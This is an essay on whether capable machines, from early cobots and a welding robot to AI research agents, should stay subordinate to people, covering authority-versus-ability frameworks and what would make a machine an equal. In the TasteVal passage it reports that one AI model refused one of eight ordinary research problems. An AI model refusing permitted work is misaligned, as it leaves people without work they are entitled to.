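# Whether a machine that outperforms people at a task can still be their subordinate at work

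## Collaborative robots and the claim that they remain support for people

A collaborative robot, or cobot, is a robot that works close to people in a shared process, usually without a safety cage. Engineers at Northwestern University and General Motors developed the first cobots in the mid-1990s, and companies now use them for tasks such as assembly, sanding, welding and quality inspection. Some cobots, and some AI systems without bodies, do particular tasks better than the people who work with them. One view is that a machine remains a support for people however good it gets. The opposing view is that whoever or whatever does a task best should, at least sometimes, have authority over it.

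### A welding cell

Charalambous (2014), in *The development of a human factors tool for the successful implementation*, studied a company in the British aerospace industry whose welders joined a high-value component by hand. The component was hard to weld because its shape and thickness varied. Each one then went through a leak test, and the company had to rework or scrap any that failed. Reworks were increasing, and the company could not rely on the manual welds to be leakproof. So it brought in a robot to do the welding to one standard, and former welders supervised the machine. It was a fixed industrial robot in a manufacturing cell; a light cobot could not have handled the payload.

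The company wanted the robot to outperform the welders at welding, as measured by a leak test. Running the automated cell also took other knowledge, much of which the welders had. The system integrator, the outside firm that supplied the cell, had not understood which features of the manual process mattered, and the company had to add a vision system for what one interviewee called "another 40k". The project team looked closely at what the operators did with their hands only after the trouble started. Another interviewee thought that many later modifications would have been unnecessary if the operators had taken part from the beginning.

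The company also had to decide who could do what when the robot failed. Engineers would support the machine, but on night shifts the operators would have to keep it running. A written plan would set out the next step after a failure, such as calling an engineer or a supervisor. One interviewee warned that if managers blamed operators for faults, the operators would soon refuse to touch the machine. Charalambous interviewed twelve people, from shop-floor operators to managers and union staff, before the robot was fully operational. The interviews are therefore good evidence of how the company meant to divide the work, but weaker evidence of how the supervision went in practice or whether the welders were better off no longer using their own skill.

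### From a steered wheel to a robot arm

The first cobots were far simpler than that welding robot. Northwestern Engineering's *20 Years Later* (2016) traces the idea to a General Motors truck plant in Fort Wayne, Indiana. Northwestern mechanical engineers Edward Colgate and Michael Peshkin watched workers there guide dashboards and heating units into truck cabs on a moving line. The work involved bulky parts and awkward angles, and the workers had back pain. The robots on the line were kept behind fences. With Prasad Akella, an engineer at General Motors, Colgate and Peshkin set out to build a machine that would guide a load while the worker kept hold of it. They called it a "programmable constraint machine" until Brent Gillespie, a postdoctoral fellow, suggested "cobot".

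Peshkin and Colgate (1996), in *"Cobots" work with people*, describe the simplest cobot, little more than a wheel with a handle above it. The wheel rolls freely, and its one motor can steer it but not drive it forward. A sensor measures which way the operator is pushing the handle. In open space, a computer turns the wheel to follow the push, so the device behaves like a furniture castor. When the device reaches a boundary that someone has defined in software, the computer turns the wheel parallel to the boundary, and any further push slides the device along it. The boundary feels to the operator like a hard, smooth wall.

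The computer sets the wheel's direction, while its speed comes entirely from the operator. Let $\beta$ be the angle between the wheel's rolling direction and the x-axis. The velocities along the two axes then satisfy $v_y / v_x = \tan \beta$, and the computer sets $\beta$. Peshkin and Colgate (1999) explain in *Cobots* that to keep the device on a curve of radius $r$ while the wheel rolls at speed $u$, the computer has to turn the wheel at the rate $\omega = u/r$. When the device is at rest, $u$ is zero, and no steering command can start it moving.

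Peshkin and Colgate compare these virtual surfaces to a straightedge. Most people draw a straight line faster and better with a ruler than freehand. General Motors applied the principle to a cobot for taking the doors off newly painted car bodies. Workers had difficulty doing this by hand without marring the paint, because the curve of the panels left only one safe path out. The cobot held the door to that path. The worker could steer freely in other phases, such as crossing the walkway to the door rack.

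A machine that could not move by itself was already better than its operator at one part of a job, and it could cancel a push in the wrong direction. On the path out of the car body, the worker could only move along the path or stop. It would still be odd to say that the machine was in charge, just as it would be odd to say that a ruler is in charge of a drawing. People had chosen the path, and the machine moved only when the worker pushed. Colgate's stated aim, in IndustryWeek's *Here Come the Cobots*, was to exploit the strengths of both the automation and the operator rather than to replace the operator.

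Guertler, Tomidei and colleagues compared definitions over the years in *When Is a Robot a Cobot?* (2023) and found that "cobot" now usually means a motor-driven arm, typically with six axes of movement, which existing staff can often program by moving it by hand. The Danish company Universal Robots began selling such arms in 2008. Colgate and Peshkin had considered powerful motors and rejected them as too dangerous. Arms with motors in their joints therefore need other safeguards, and the international standard for industrial robots recognises four. The arm can stop when a person comes close, move only when a person guides it by hand, slow down as a person approaches, or limit its power and force so that a collision does less harm.

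Cobots are no longer guaranteed to stay still unless a person pushes them. A European Commission article on SOPHIA, an EU-funded project that has worked with Volkswagen, presents them as "allies" of factory workers. Ajoudani, a researcher on the project, says the next step is to make cobots better at acting on their own, with specially trained people to oversee them.

### What "collaboration" means in a factory

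Two people carrying a couch collaborate in the ordinary sense because they want the same result, feel each other push and pull, and can each object that the couch won't fit through the door. Engineers use "collaborate" more narrowly, to mean sharing a task, a time or a space.

Guertler and colleagues use a scale that starts with a robot physically separated from people. In "coexistence", person and robot share a space but do separate tasks, and the robot stops or moves out of the way. In "cooperation", they work alongside each other on linked tasks with little interaction. In "collaboration", at the far end of the scale, they work closely together on one task. Most of the people whom Guertler and colleagues interviewed in Australia said that they did not use their cobots collaboratively in this sense. They had often bought cobots because they were cheaper, were easier to set up and took up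 less floor space. Fifteen interviews in one country cannot give a reliable proportion, but they show that calling a machine a cobot says little about how it is used. One integrator remarked that selling a collaborative robot does not make the application collaborative. A researcher wanted to count a large industrial robot with a 200 kg payload as a cobot in some situations, because of how it performed. Whether a machine is a subordinate also depends on how it and people divide the work, so the welding robot is a fair test case even though nobody would sell it as a cobot.

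Guertler and colleagues also sort cobots by autonomy, from passive devices like the steered wheel to machines that carry out a task and react to problems without human input. Neither scale measures authority, which is what an actor is permitted to decide or do, including giving orders to others. A robot could work closely with a person, need no input from anyone, and still be subordinate because a person may direct, overrule or stop it.

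Aldinhas Ferreira and Fletcher, in *The 21st Century Industrial Robot* (2022), object to the word "collaboration" because it implies agency and free will, which artificial systems lack. They say designers have to make such systems collaborative by fitting them to human needs and values. Cusano (2023), in *Cobot and Sobot*, takes nearly the opposite view. For her, to collaborate is to interact with someone while respecting their nature, and collaboration is the form that sociality takes at work, so cobots are essentially social. This disagreement affects whether "teammate" is the right word for a robot. It matters much less to who should give the orders, since Cusano's own examples of social machines include ones that can respect the roles assigned to them.

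### The two rival claims

The claim that cobots remain support for people has two parts. The first is that a machine does not become a person's equal by outperforming them. The second is that outperforming a person does not by itself give the machine authority over the work or the person. Aldinhas Ferreira comes close to asserting both in her own chapter of the 2022 book, where she asks that intelligent technology remain a human tool for enhancing and augmenting work. A 1997 statement by Billings on automation designed around its human users, which Charalambous cites, concerns only authority. It requires that operators remain in command of the system, actively involved and informed about what it is doing.

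Standing and command are separate, so someone could accept one part of the claim and reject the other. A foreman and a welder are equals as human beings, but the foreman gives the orders. Drivers stop when a traffic light turns red, though nobody thinks the light is their equal. So a person might agree that no robot is the equal of a welder and still want the robot's sensor reading to prevail when it conflicts with what the welder sees.

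The rival claim is that authority should follow ability, meaning the skill and resources to perceive, choose and carry out an adequate action. The welding case shows the appeal of this claim, since the company gave the weld to a machine because the human results were not good enough. The same reasoning would seem to apply to rejecting a part, changing a setting or halting the line, if the machine turned out to be better at those too. The modest form of the claim covers only those decisions, under those conditions, in which the machine has been shown to do better. A more sweeping form would put the best performer in charge of the whole operation. The welding case counts against that form, because the robot could make the better weld but nobody supposed that it could run the cell.

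For a long time, defenders of human command hardly needed to answer the claim that the more capable party should be in charge, because that claim also favored people. The usual case for collaborative robots (cobots), which Guertler and colleagues repeat, is that they combine a robot's endurance and strength with human cognition and creativity. If people are the better judges, their ability alone is enough to justify letting them direct the work.

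### Beyond the factory

That division of strengths no longer holds everywhere. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments in AI research, using eight problems in areas such as selecting training data for language models. The person or model being tested, called the Researcher, described an experiment, and a separate AI model, the same for every Researcher, programmed and ran it. The Researcher then read the report and decided what to try next. Each attempt was limited to 40 hours of computation on a single processor and 120 hours of elapsed time. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two per problem, who had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The best human attempt on each problem was the standard for comparison.

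Their main measure is a ratio of computing time:

$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{\text{compute the expert needs to reach a given score}}{\text{compute the model needs to reach the same score}}$$

If the expert needs 20 hours and the model 10, the multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reached 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It refused one of the eight problems, and when it and the experts were scored on only the other seven, the multiplier was 2.25. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary. The interval is wide because results varied enormously between problems, so it is more certain that the model beat the best recruited experts than that its multiplier was 2.3. Jaffe and Sherburn put more trust in the trend, in which the multiplier of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

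In the welding cell, the machine took over the handwork and people kept the judgement. Here the model was better than people at one part of the judgement, choosing experiments, and it directed another machine as it did so. Keeping people in command of such work therefore requires a reason other than their skill at choosing experiments.

But the model's lead covered only part of a researcher's job. Jaffe and Sherburn picked the problems, so their test does not measure the ability to find one worth solving. Models were also worse than the experts at deciding whether a result meant anything. In the strongest human attempts, the expert first measured how much scores varied from run to run and later discarded any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. The problems also came with a clear score, which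 real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four problems, the multiplier of the older Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four problems, that drop was not statistically significant, and the comparison put the model at a disadvantage because the experts had been able to see the score.

It is unclear what outperforming people would mean in judging which research is worth doing. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark tests how well models evaluate AI safety research proposals. It mainly measures agreement with experienced researchers, in cases where those researchers agree with each other, because there is no independent answer to check against. A model could outscore an individual researcher on such a test, but the test could never show that the model's judgment was better than the researchers' shared verdict.

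## Performance, ability, control and authority

A machine outperforms a person if it scores better on a stated task by a stated measure. A different task, measure or person can reverse the result. So we can conclude little about who should be in charge of what from the general claim that machines are now better than people.

### Better than whom, and at what

*AppSci-Bench* (2026) tests whether language models can build and improve AI agents. Two people also attempted each task under conditions close to the model's. They could question a simulated business user, had a soft limit of four hours, and were scored by the same procedure. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 trailed the stronger of the two people on most tasks, and on three tasks it did no better than either of them, but neither side was consistently ahead. The people could also use Opus 4.8 as an assistant, so the comparison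 is useful to an employer whose staff will have AI tools, but it is poor evidence of how the model compares with unaided people.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that AI outperformed physicians at diagnosing cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. But the physicians were generalists who could not search for information, and a specialist with access to the literature might have done better. For office tasks and household chores, the paper assumes a human score of 100% because people do such things routinely, though office workers presumably make mistakes.

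Claims of "human-level" AI also depend on which humans took the test. According to *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026), researchers often use people who are easy to recruit, such as graduate students. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, working with the same instructions and tools as the machine. That would be a good standard for comparing a machine with people in general, but a bad one for deciding who should be in charge of a weld, because most adults cannot weld. For that decision, the machine should be compared with whoever would otherwise hold the authority, with the training and tools they would have at work.

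Performance measures also leave things out. The leak test in the British welding cell did not measure what a weld cost or how quickly production recovered after a fault.

### Doing the work, dividing it and choosing its purpose

Outperforming people at one task shows only that a machine is better at that task. A shared job also involves dividing the work and deciding what it is for. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on humanoid robots, distinguishes who performs each task from when robots should guide people and when they should follow people's preferences. Whoever divides the work usually has more power than someone who does a share of it. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), which concerns supply chains, ranks authority to distribute and synchronise the activities of several actors as the highest degree of influence that a company can delegate to an AI system.

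Dividing work also takes different skills from doing it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) borrows two ideas from the study of human organisations. "Span of control" is the limit of what one manager can oversee, which varies with the goal and the field. Critical tasks may need closer and more expensive oversight. An "authority gradient" is a difference in standing between people who work together, and a steep one can stop less experienced workers from voicing concerns about a request. Someone who allocates work has to judge how closely to watch it and how to hear about problems, and a robot's record on a leak test is no evidence that it could do either.

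In the welding cell, the company decided to make leakproof components and assigned the welding to the robot. The robot's welding skill was irrelevant to whether leakproof components were worth the money. A future machine might also be good at such decisions, but it would need a separate record of success to show it. Choosing goals, like judging which research is worth doing, may have no agreed measure of success on which to base such a record.

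### Ability, authority, control and responsibility

*Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems* (Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, 2024) builds on a framework that Frank Flemisch, a German researcher on human-machine systems, had developed with others by 2012. The framework was applied mainly to highly automated vehicles and rests on four concepts.

Control means influencing a situation enough that it develops, or stays, the way the actor prefers. The actor usually does this in a loop of perceiving the situation, choosing an action, acting, and perceiving the result. Ability here includes both skill and resources such as time, tools and staff. Responsibility means having to answer for the outcome.

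Authority has two levels. Control authority is permission to exercise a certain share of the control, and change authority is permission to change those shares. A driver who switches on cruise control hands over control of the speed but keeps the change authority, because the driver can switch cruise control off again.

An actor needs ability to exercise control and authority to be permitted to exercise it, but may have both and still fail to do so. For example, a supervisor who has the skill and the right to stop a robot may not be watching it.

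The framework's central rule consists of two inequalities:

$$\text{responsibility} \le \text{authority} \le \text{ability}$$

Each term stands for a share of the control over a task. It would be unwise to give anyone authority over more of the task than they are able to control, and unfair to hold them responsible for more of it than they had the authority and ability to control.

### Rider, parent and captain

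The framework draws on examples of cooperation much older than computers. A horse is stronger and faster than its rider, yet the rider normally has the higher authority, except in an emergency, when the horse may react before the rider has noticed any danger. The rider controls the horse quite directly with a tight rein and more indirectly with a loose one, but keeps most of the responsibility even with a loose rein. The breeder or owner is responsible only if the horse behaves outside the accepted range.

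The view that authority follows ability fits better when a parent and a young child cross a busy road. The parent decides when to cross, mainly because the parent is better at judging the traffic and can carry the child out of danger. If something goes wrong, the parent is fully responsible.

In an aircraft, one pilot flies while the other assists, and they exchange control using set phrases. The captain can take over at any time, so when the co-pilot is flying, the co-pilot has control and the captain has the change authority. Captains usually have more experience, but they may not be the more able pilot in a particular situation.

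The horse is a weaker counterexample to "authority follows ability" than it first appears. A supporter of that view can reply that the horse is better at running and the rider is better at deciding where to go, so each leads in what it does better. That reply does not work for the captain, who has the same kind of abilities as the co-pilot and may be less able on the day. The captain still has the last word because someone must have it and the crew needs to know in advance who that is.

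The horse shows that subordination depends on more than relative strength. People have ridden horses and driven horse carts for about 5,000 years, as Flemisch and colleagues point out, but they do not ride tigers, and zebras are much harder to tame. A rider and horse use the bit and reins to signal to each other where they mean to go. If people can steer a very capable machine in a similar way, it could be a better subordinate than a much weaker machine that they cannot steer.

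### What the rule requires

The inequality between authority and ability excludes actors who lack the required ability, but being outperformed does not in itself disqualify anyone. Suppose that deciding when to stop a production line requires a score of 70 on some test, and that the supervisor scores 80 and the robot 95. The rule allows either to hold the authority. If the supervisor scored 60, the rule would exclude the supervisor, whatever the robot scored.

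In their 2024 chapter, Flemisch and colleagues keep this structure and add autonomy, meaning enough freedom from other influences for an actor's own control to count. They reserve the term "meaningful human control" for people who have enough ability, autonomy and authority to control a situation. These requirements are again minimums, so a person can meet them even if a machine has more ability, autonomy or authority.

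But the minimum standard can rise. If a robot finds 99 leaks out of 100, a company may no longer accept an inspector who finds 90, even though 90 was good enough before the robot arrived. Supporters of machine authority could then argue that the inspector is unqualified, not just worse than the robot. They would still need to show that 90 is now too low, which depends on how much harm a missed leak does and how much it costs to prevent one.

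The framework counts an actor's resources as part of its ability, and these include the abilities of others at its disposal. A supervisor who cannot weld but commands a robot that can is, in this sense, able to get a component welded. A more capable subordinate can therefore increase the ability of the person in charge, which favors human command. The argument is somewhat circular, because the supervisor has the robot's ability only by having authority over the robot. It is also limited, because the supervisor personally needs to be able to tell when the robot is going wrong and know what to do about it.

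The framework also includes a tendency for authority to catch up with ability, especially because people who rate their own abilities highly want authority to match. This is an observation about what people want, not a rule. If it were a rule, it and the minimum would together make authority equal to ability, and every improvement in a machine would entitle it to more authority. One reason to promote able employees is that they may resent having to obey a less able boss, or leave. A cobot will do neither, so this reason does not apply to it.

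HAVEit, an EU-funded project on highly automated cars and trucks, had to decide what happens when a person does fall below the minimum. It treated a "level of automation" as a distribution of control between driver and machine, on a scale from fully manual to fully automated. The test vehicles had assisted, semi-automated and highly automated modes. In normal driving, only the driver had the authority to change modes, though the vehicle could suggest a change. The vehicle could take more control if it had to brake faster than the driver could react, or if the driver failed to respond to escalating alarms. If it could not hand control back in time, it came to a safe stop.

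In these situations the vehicle gained authority because the driver could not cope. It did not have to be the better driver in general. The driver could still override it in an emergency, despite being too slow to handle the situation. This broke the rule that authority should not exceed ability, but the designers knowingly accepted it because the law required that drivers always be able to override the automation.

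### Capability deltas

A more recent proposal, *Exploring Capability-Based Control Distributions of Human-Robot Teams Through Capability Deltas* (Mandischer, Usai and colleagues, 2024), starts from IMBA, a German procedure for matching people, particularly people with disabilities, to the demands of a job. IMBA scores capabilities such as lifting, reaching and trunk movement on the same scale as the demands of the work. In this paper, the scale runs from 0 to 5.

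For a capability $j$, let $c_j^H$ be the human's score and $c_j^A$ the score of the autonomous machine. A function $f_j$ combines them into a score for the team:

$$c_j^T = f_j(c_j^H, c_j^A)$$

If action $k$ requires a level $r_j^k$ of that capability, the capability delta is the gap between the requirement and what the team can do:

$$\delta_j^{Tk} = r_j^k - c_j^T$$

A positive delta is a shortfall and a negative one is a surplus. The scores $c_j^H$ and $c_j^A$ are capacities, the most each member could contribute, though in practice each usually contributes less.

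Suppose a lift requires a score of 4, and the person can manage 3 and the robot 4. Lifting is "summative", meaning the contributions add up, so the team can divide the lift in several ways.

| Person contributes | Robot contributes | Team total | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Most capabilities do not add up in this way. If an object is one point beyond a person's reach, a robot with a reach of only one point cannot help. The robot must be able to reach the object on its own, and it can then bring the object within the person's reach.

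Three divisions of the lift in the table have a delta of zero, and they range from the person doing most of the work to the robot doing all of it. The method can show which divisions will lift the object, but choosing among them requires a further aim. Mandischer and colleagues suggest that keeping the person as involved as possible may be good for motivation and acceptance.

### Should the stronger partner divide the work?

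Given these definitions, Mandischer and colleagues find it reasonable to assume that the machine will decide how to distribute control in most teams where one member limits what the team can do and the other fills the gap. Their reason is that the member filling the gap has more in reserve and is usually the machine. They call this "control authority", but in Flemisch's terms it is change authority. They also describe the arrangement as "unbalanced" and decline to draw a firm conclusion from it.

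Mandischer and colleagues see a conflict with the rule that ability should not be smaller than authority. Their inference holds only if spare capability for a task brings with it the ability to divide the task well, a premise they do not supply. A porter who helps a traveller with heavy luggage has strength to spare, but the traveller can still decide which bags to carry. Whether there is a conflict depends on how well the machine can allocate work, which cannot be inferred from its spare capability.

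Their own trial supports this. A man with paraplegia and limited use of his fingers assembled parts with a robot arm, which he knew people were directing. Working alone, he could just reach a distant part by stretching far forward and propping himself up on his other arm. His posture was bad, but he found the work fulfilling. When the robot brought the part closer, his posture improved, but he disliked the help because it made the task too easy. He could hardly insert a screw at all on his own. When the robot placed the screw and he drove it in, he found the work fulfilling and was no longer embarrassed about dropping screws.

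The robot was more than capable of both tasks. The tasks differed in how much the man could still do and what he wanted to do, and he knew more about that than the robot's programmers did. The trial shows that a team can meet every physical requirement and still divide the work badly. It cannot show how well a machine would allocate work, because there was only one participant and the robot was not choosing for itself.

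Mandischer, Füller and colleagues (2025), in *Conjugated Capabilities*, concede that applying the deltas directly leads automation to take over work that people can still do. Their revised procedure uses the person's own reserves first. Suppose a task requires 4 for reaching and 1 for bending the trunk, and the person scores 3 on both. The deltas (requirement minus score) are 1 and −2. Leaning forward might lower the reaching requirement to 3 and raise the bending requirement to 2. The deltas are then 0 and −1, and the person can do the task without help. The procedure also allows some tolerance, because people can temporarily exceed their assessed scores. It counts the person as unable to do the task alone only if no such shift works. A machine could carry out this procedure, but people would have chosen its policy of favoring human involvement.

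The 2024 paper relies on *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2019) for evidence that machines should divide the work. In one experiment, 449 people recruited online and an image-recognition system classified the same 100 pictures, with ten possible labels for each. The system alone got 77.0% right and people alone averaged 71.7%. People who could pass pictures to the system averaged 74.0%, which was not significantly better than people alone. When the system could pass pictures to people, the average was 87.0%.

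The system was better than people at classifying pictures, and a separate ability, estimating its own chance of being right, made it better at delegating too. Its scores implied an average chance of 76.9%, almost exactly its actual accuracy. It handed a picture to a person whenever its estimate fell below 71.7%, the average human accuracy. People delegated sensibly on easy pictures, but on hard ones their choices were unrelated to difficulty. In a further experiment, Fügener and colleagues explained a good delegation rule to some people and enforced it for others, but accuracy improved by less than three percentage points because people did not know well enough when they were wrong.

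This supports giving change authority to whichever party best knows its own limits. It does not support giving it to the more capable party, since the system gained by handing work to a partner who was less accurate on average. The experimenters wrote the delegation rule, set its threshold and applied it to the answers afterwards, so nobody took instructions from the system. A machine that divides work under a rule that people set and can withdraw is still a subordinate. The participants also had little reason to care which pictures they classified, unlike the man at the assembly table, who cared a good deal about which movements were left to him.

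### Who leads which functions

Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements*, looked at how designers and regulators divide these functions. They collected 361 requirements from 14 sources, including NASA, US aviation and international robot standards, and sorted them into 21 subcategories. They marked each subcategory as human-led, robot-led, shared, or some combination. They matched these labels to a ten-level scale of automation associated with the engineer Thomas Sheridan, on which the machine does more at higher levels. Human-led corresponds to levels 1 to 4, shared to levels 5 and 6, and robot-led to levels 7 to 10.

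The four purely human-led subcategories cover restarting the system after a failure, configuring it, choosing its level of automation, and the constraints on human operators. Seven are purely robot-led, but this doesn't show that robots have greater authority, because five of the seven consist of informing people. The robot has to record data, show its status, announce changes of mode, explain its recommendations and give notice when it can't handle a problem. A junior employee has similar duties towards a manager. The other two are monitoring human performance and entering a safe mode, and the robot acts to control the situation only in the second. "Robot-led" therefore often means that the robot must take the initiative, without implying that anyone must obey it. Matching the label to the top levels of Sheridan's scale obscures this distinction.

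Robots lead in detecting failures, people typically choose the response, and both carry it out. If the automatic safeguards fail, human override is the last layer of control. So a robot may be much better than its operator at noticing faults, while the operator still decides what to do about them.

Mavridou and colleagues also interviewed five specialists, who questioned the assumption that control mainly flows from people to robots. They said a robot may have to guide people or temporarily take over from them when there are errors, uncertainty or time pressure. One US aviation requirement in the collection already calls for automation to adapt when the user ignores a critical amount of information, although the taxonomy lists it under a purely human-led heading.

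The taxonomy is evidence of what standards and designers require, mostly in Western sources, but not of which arrangements work best. Mavridou and colleagues also checked it against 448 requirements from 19 other sources. Only four of these requirements dealt with override and shut-down, and only one with recovery from failure, so designers have specified very little about the moments when authority is most likely to shift between people and machines.

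## What would make a machine an equal

In the requirements that Mavridou and colleagues collected, robots lead in detecting failures and people typically choose the response. Whether this makes a robot and its operator unequal depends on the comparison, since the robot may be better at noticing faults, the operator may have more say, and the production line may depend equally on both. "Equal" has at least four meanings at work, and people who disagree about whether a machine is an equal may mean different things by it.

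### Four kinds of equality

Two parties are equal in performance if they score the same on a stated task by a stated measure. They are equal in contribution if their parts of the work matter equally to the result, and equal in rank if neither has authority over the other. They are equal in moral standing if their interests count equally, so that harming one is as serious as harming the other.

A machine can perform as well as a person without being their equal in any other respect. Suppose a welding robot and a master welder each made 98 leakproof components out of 100 in a trial, and the company then gave the robot all the production work and had the welder supervise it. The robot now does the welding, the welder has the authority, and only the welder can be treated unjustly.

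If a person and a stronger robot each take half of a load, their contributions are equal, even if the person can stop the robot at any moment. Contributions of different kinds are harder to compare. *Ethical Design of a Robot Platform for Disabled Employees* reports interviews in which participants imagined robots and disabled employees making up for each other's weaknesses. The robot might have trouble picking up a screw, and the employee might forget where a part goes. If the product needs both the screw and the part in the right place, there may be no answer to who contributed more.

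A machine can be equal to people in rank alone. Suppose a company has three inspectors, one of them a computer program, and gives each one vote on whether to reject a part. The program may find more faults than the other two and do most of the examining, and it has no interests that anyone could harm. It is their equal only within the vote, since the people can also switch it off. A master welder and an apprentice on the first day, by contrast, are equals only in moral standing.

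The fact that a robot welds as well as a person does not by itself show that the robot is her equal. To conclude that they have equal moral standing, we would also have to assume that skill determines how much someone's interests count. An apprentice's interests would then count for less than a master's, which hardly anyone believes. A conclusion about rank would require the assumption that expertise gives a right to command, which needs its own argument.

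People value their own contribution to a task separately from performance. *Human–AI collaboration* describes an experiment in which people played a decision-making game with AI partners. They preferred partners that left them something meaningful to do, and a partner's productivity did not strongly predict whether they liked working with it.

### Teammates and colleagues

In *What's the Best Role for a Robot?* (2008), Groom compared the robots of the time, most of which had modest roles, with the "teammates" that many researchers hoped to build. A Roomba vacuum cleaner completes a task that a person sets, and a search-and-rescue robot is a tool that extends what its operator can see and reach. Successful teammates share a goal and a similar understanding of the task, put the team's needs before their own, know their roles and trust each other. Groom and Clifford Nass had criticised the idea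 of robot teammates a year earlier, and she again doubted that it was the right goal. Her most basic requirement was conversation, because without it people cannot be sure that a machine shares their goal, and no robot of the time came close to meeting it. Language models have since removed much of that obstacle, but a robot has no needs of its own to put after the team's.

Nothing on Groom's list requires equal rank. Human teams have captains, and knowing one's role can include knowing whom to obey, so a robot could be a teammate and still be a subordinate. The dispute over "tool or teammate" is mostly about whether people should rely on a machine as they rely on each other. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* mentions the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's framework for human-centred AI, which calls for safe, reliable and trustworthy interactions, and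 a good tool could provide those.

People often respond to a machine as more than a tool. In one study that Groom cites, half the families formed social relationships with their Roombas. A bomb-disposal specialist quoted in *Feeling with a robot* called his robot Elly and coaxed it along from the controls. *Feeling with a robot* also reports anecdotal evidence that soldiers who feel for a robot might put themselves in danger to save it. They would then be treating the robot as a moral equal, and could die because of that judgment even if it were wrong.

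A machine may more easily qualify as a colleague. The philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids argued in 2020 that robots can be good colleagues, and The Ethics Blog (2020) summarises their criteria. A good colleague works well with others towards a goal, is reliable, keeps work pleasant, treats people with respect, helps when needed and learns along with others. These criteria mostly concern behaviour in particular work situations, whereas people also care about the inner life of a friend or spouse. Nyholm and Smids think that many robots already meet several of them. Pär Segerdahl, who edits the blog, adds the example of a grocery manager who advertised for someone who "likes people", in quotation marks, meaning someone who acts that way, whatever they feel.

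Bieber and Unruh (2025), in *The Potential and Limitations of Artificial Colleagues*, reply by asking what people gain from colleagues. One gain is solidarity, which involves putting one's own projects aside to help with someone else's, and an AI assistant has no projects of its own. Another gain is recognition from someone who knows how hard the work is. A machine might correctly infer that a weld was difficult, but it has never struggled with one. They accept that people and machines can share achievements, and that a machine's help and praise can be useful, but they object that the machine only simulates the rest. They compare this with discovering that one's friends were actors who never cared.

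The comparison is more convincing for friends than for colleagues. Someone who learned that a helpful colleague had never cared about them might be disappointed but still glad of the help. Nyholm has since suggested that robots might be good colleagues only to a very limited degree, and Bieber and Unruh say this is compatible with their argument. How much collegiality depends on feeling is still disputed, and the answer probably differs between a warehouse and a hospice.

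Being a good colleague is different from being a colleague at all. Betzler and Löschke (2021), in *Collegial Relationships*, count two people as colleagues if they share at least two of three things: the kind of work they do, an institution or common purpose, and a level of responsibility. The criteria describe a relation between peers, and Betzler and Löschke say that people in strongly asymmetrical power relationships are not colleagues. A welding robot whose operator can reprogram it or switch it off is in an extremely asymmetrical relationship, so it would not count as a colleague, even though it does the same kind of work as the welders in the same company. They also hold that a good colleague has to be proficient at the job, so a robot that improves at welding meets one more requirement for being a good colleague but comes no closer to being a peer.

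In *Cobot and Sobot*, Cusano borrows Aristotle's distinction between what something could become and what it already is. She calls a cobot social "in potency" and a social robot, or "sobot", social "in act", based on how far their AI has developed. On this view, better AI brings a machine closer to people by letting it interact and decide more independently. But social relationships can be unequal in many ways, as they are between people and dogs and were in medieval courts.

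The word "partner" also has a weak and a strong sense. In the weak sense, a machine is a partner if it works with a person towards a goal that the person has defined, even if nobody has anticipated everything the machine may do. In the strong sense, which one could call social partnership, the partners are broadly equal as beings, as two people are when they act together intentionally. A machine can be a partner in the weak sense and still be a subordinate. Engineers seem mostly to want partners in the weak sense.

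### Designed products and real peers

Evans, Robbins and Bryson (2023), in *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?*, object even to calling AI systems collaborators. Their argument has roughly three steps:

1. Collaboration assumes that the parties are, or behave as if they are, of similar status, meaning that they are capable of comparable forms of intentional action, moral agency or moral responsibility.
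2. Current AI systems are not of similar status to people.
3. So it is inaccurate to say that people collaborate with them.

They support the second step by describing machines as heteronomous, or governed by someone else. A machine may have considerable independence in how it pursues its ends, but at least one human always chooses those ends. That person's interests may differ from those of whoever works beside the machine.

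The first step looks too strong as a claim about what the word means. A parent and a four-year-old can bake a cake together, and a shepherd works with a dog, though the members of each pair don't have comparable moral responsibility. Defenders of robot colleagues could also use the phrase "or behave as if they are" to argue that a machine qualifies if it behaves convincingly enough.

Evans, Robbins and Bryson's better argument is that AI in the workplace is mainly an extension of capital, and that the employer will usually own and operate an AI "co-worker". This argument does not depend on the meaning of "collaborate". Suppose a robot passes parts to an assembler and records how long she takes with each one. If the company introduces it as her new teammate, she may treat it as someone on her side. A human teammate would share her interest in decent pay and breaks, and might keep quiet about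 a slow afternoon. The robot has no such interest, and the employer decides who sees the times it records.

Human colleagues also work for the employer's goals, but they have goals of their own and can refuse, bargain or leave. The argument is weaker when the worker owns the machine. A self-employed welder who buys a cobot chooses its goals herself, and nobody is misleading her if she calls it her partner. So the argument is a reason for employers to be open about whom a machine serves, but it does not show that machines and people are unequal in every workplace.

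### Two people, two robots and a piano

The philosopher Miller (2025), in *Robots, institutional roles and joint action*, gives a more exact account of what machines lack. A joint action, for him, is one in which several agents act in order to realise the same end. Suppose that A does $x$ and B does $y$, and that $e$ is an end, such as having a piano on a truck. A and B act jointly if and only if:

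1. A does $x$ intentionally, and B does $y$ intentionally.
2. Each acts if and only if they believe that the other has acted, is acting or will act.
3. Each has the end $e$ and acts in order to realise it.
4. They mutually and truly believe that A does $x$ and B does $y$.
5. They mutually and truly believe that conditions 2 and 3 hold.

Condition 2 applies only in relation to the shared end. If A also wants the exercise, A might lift one end of the piano whether or not B turns up.

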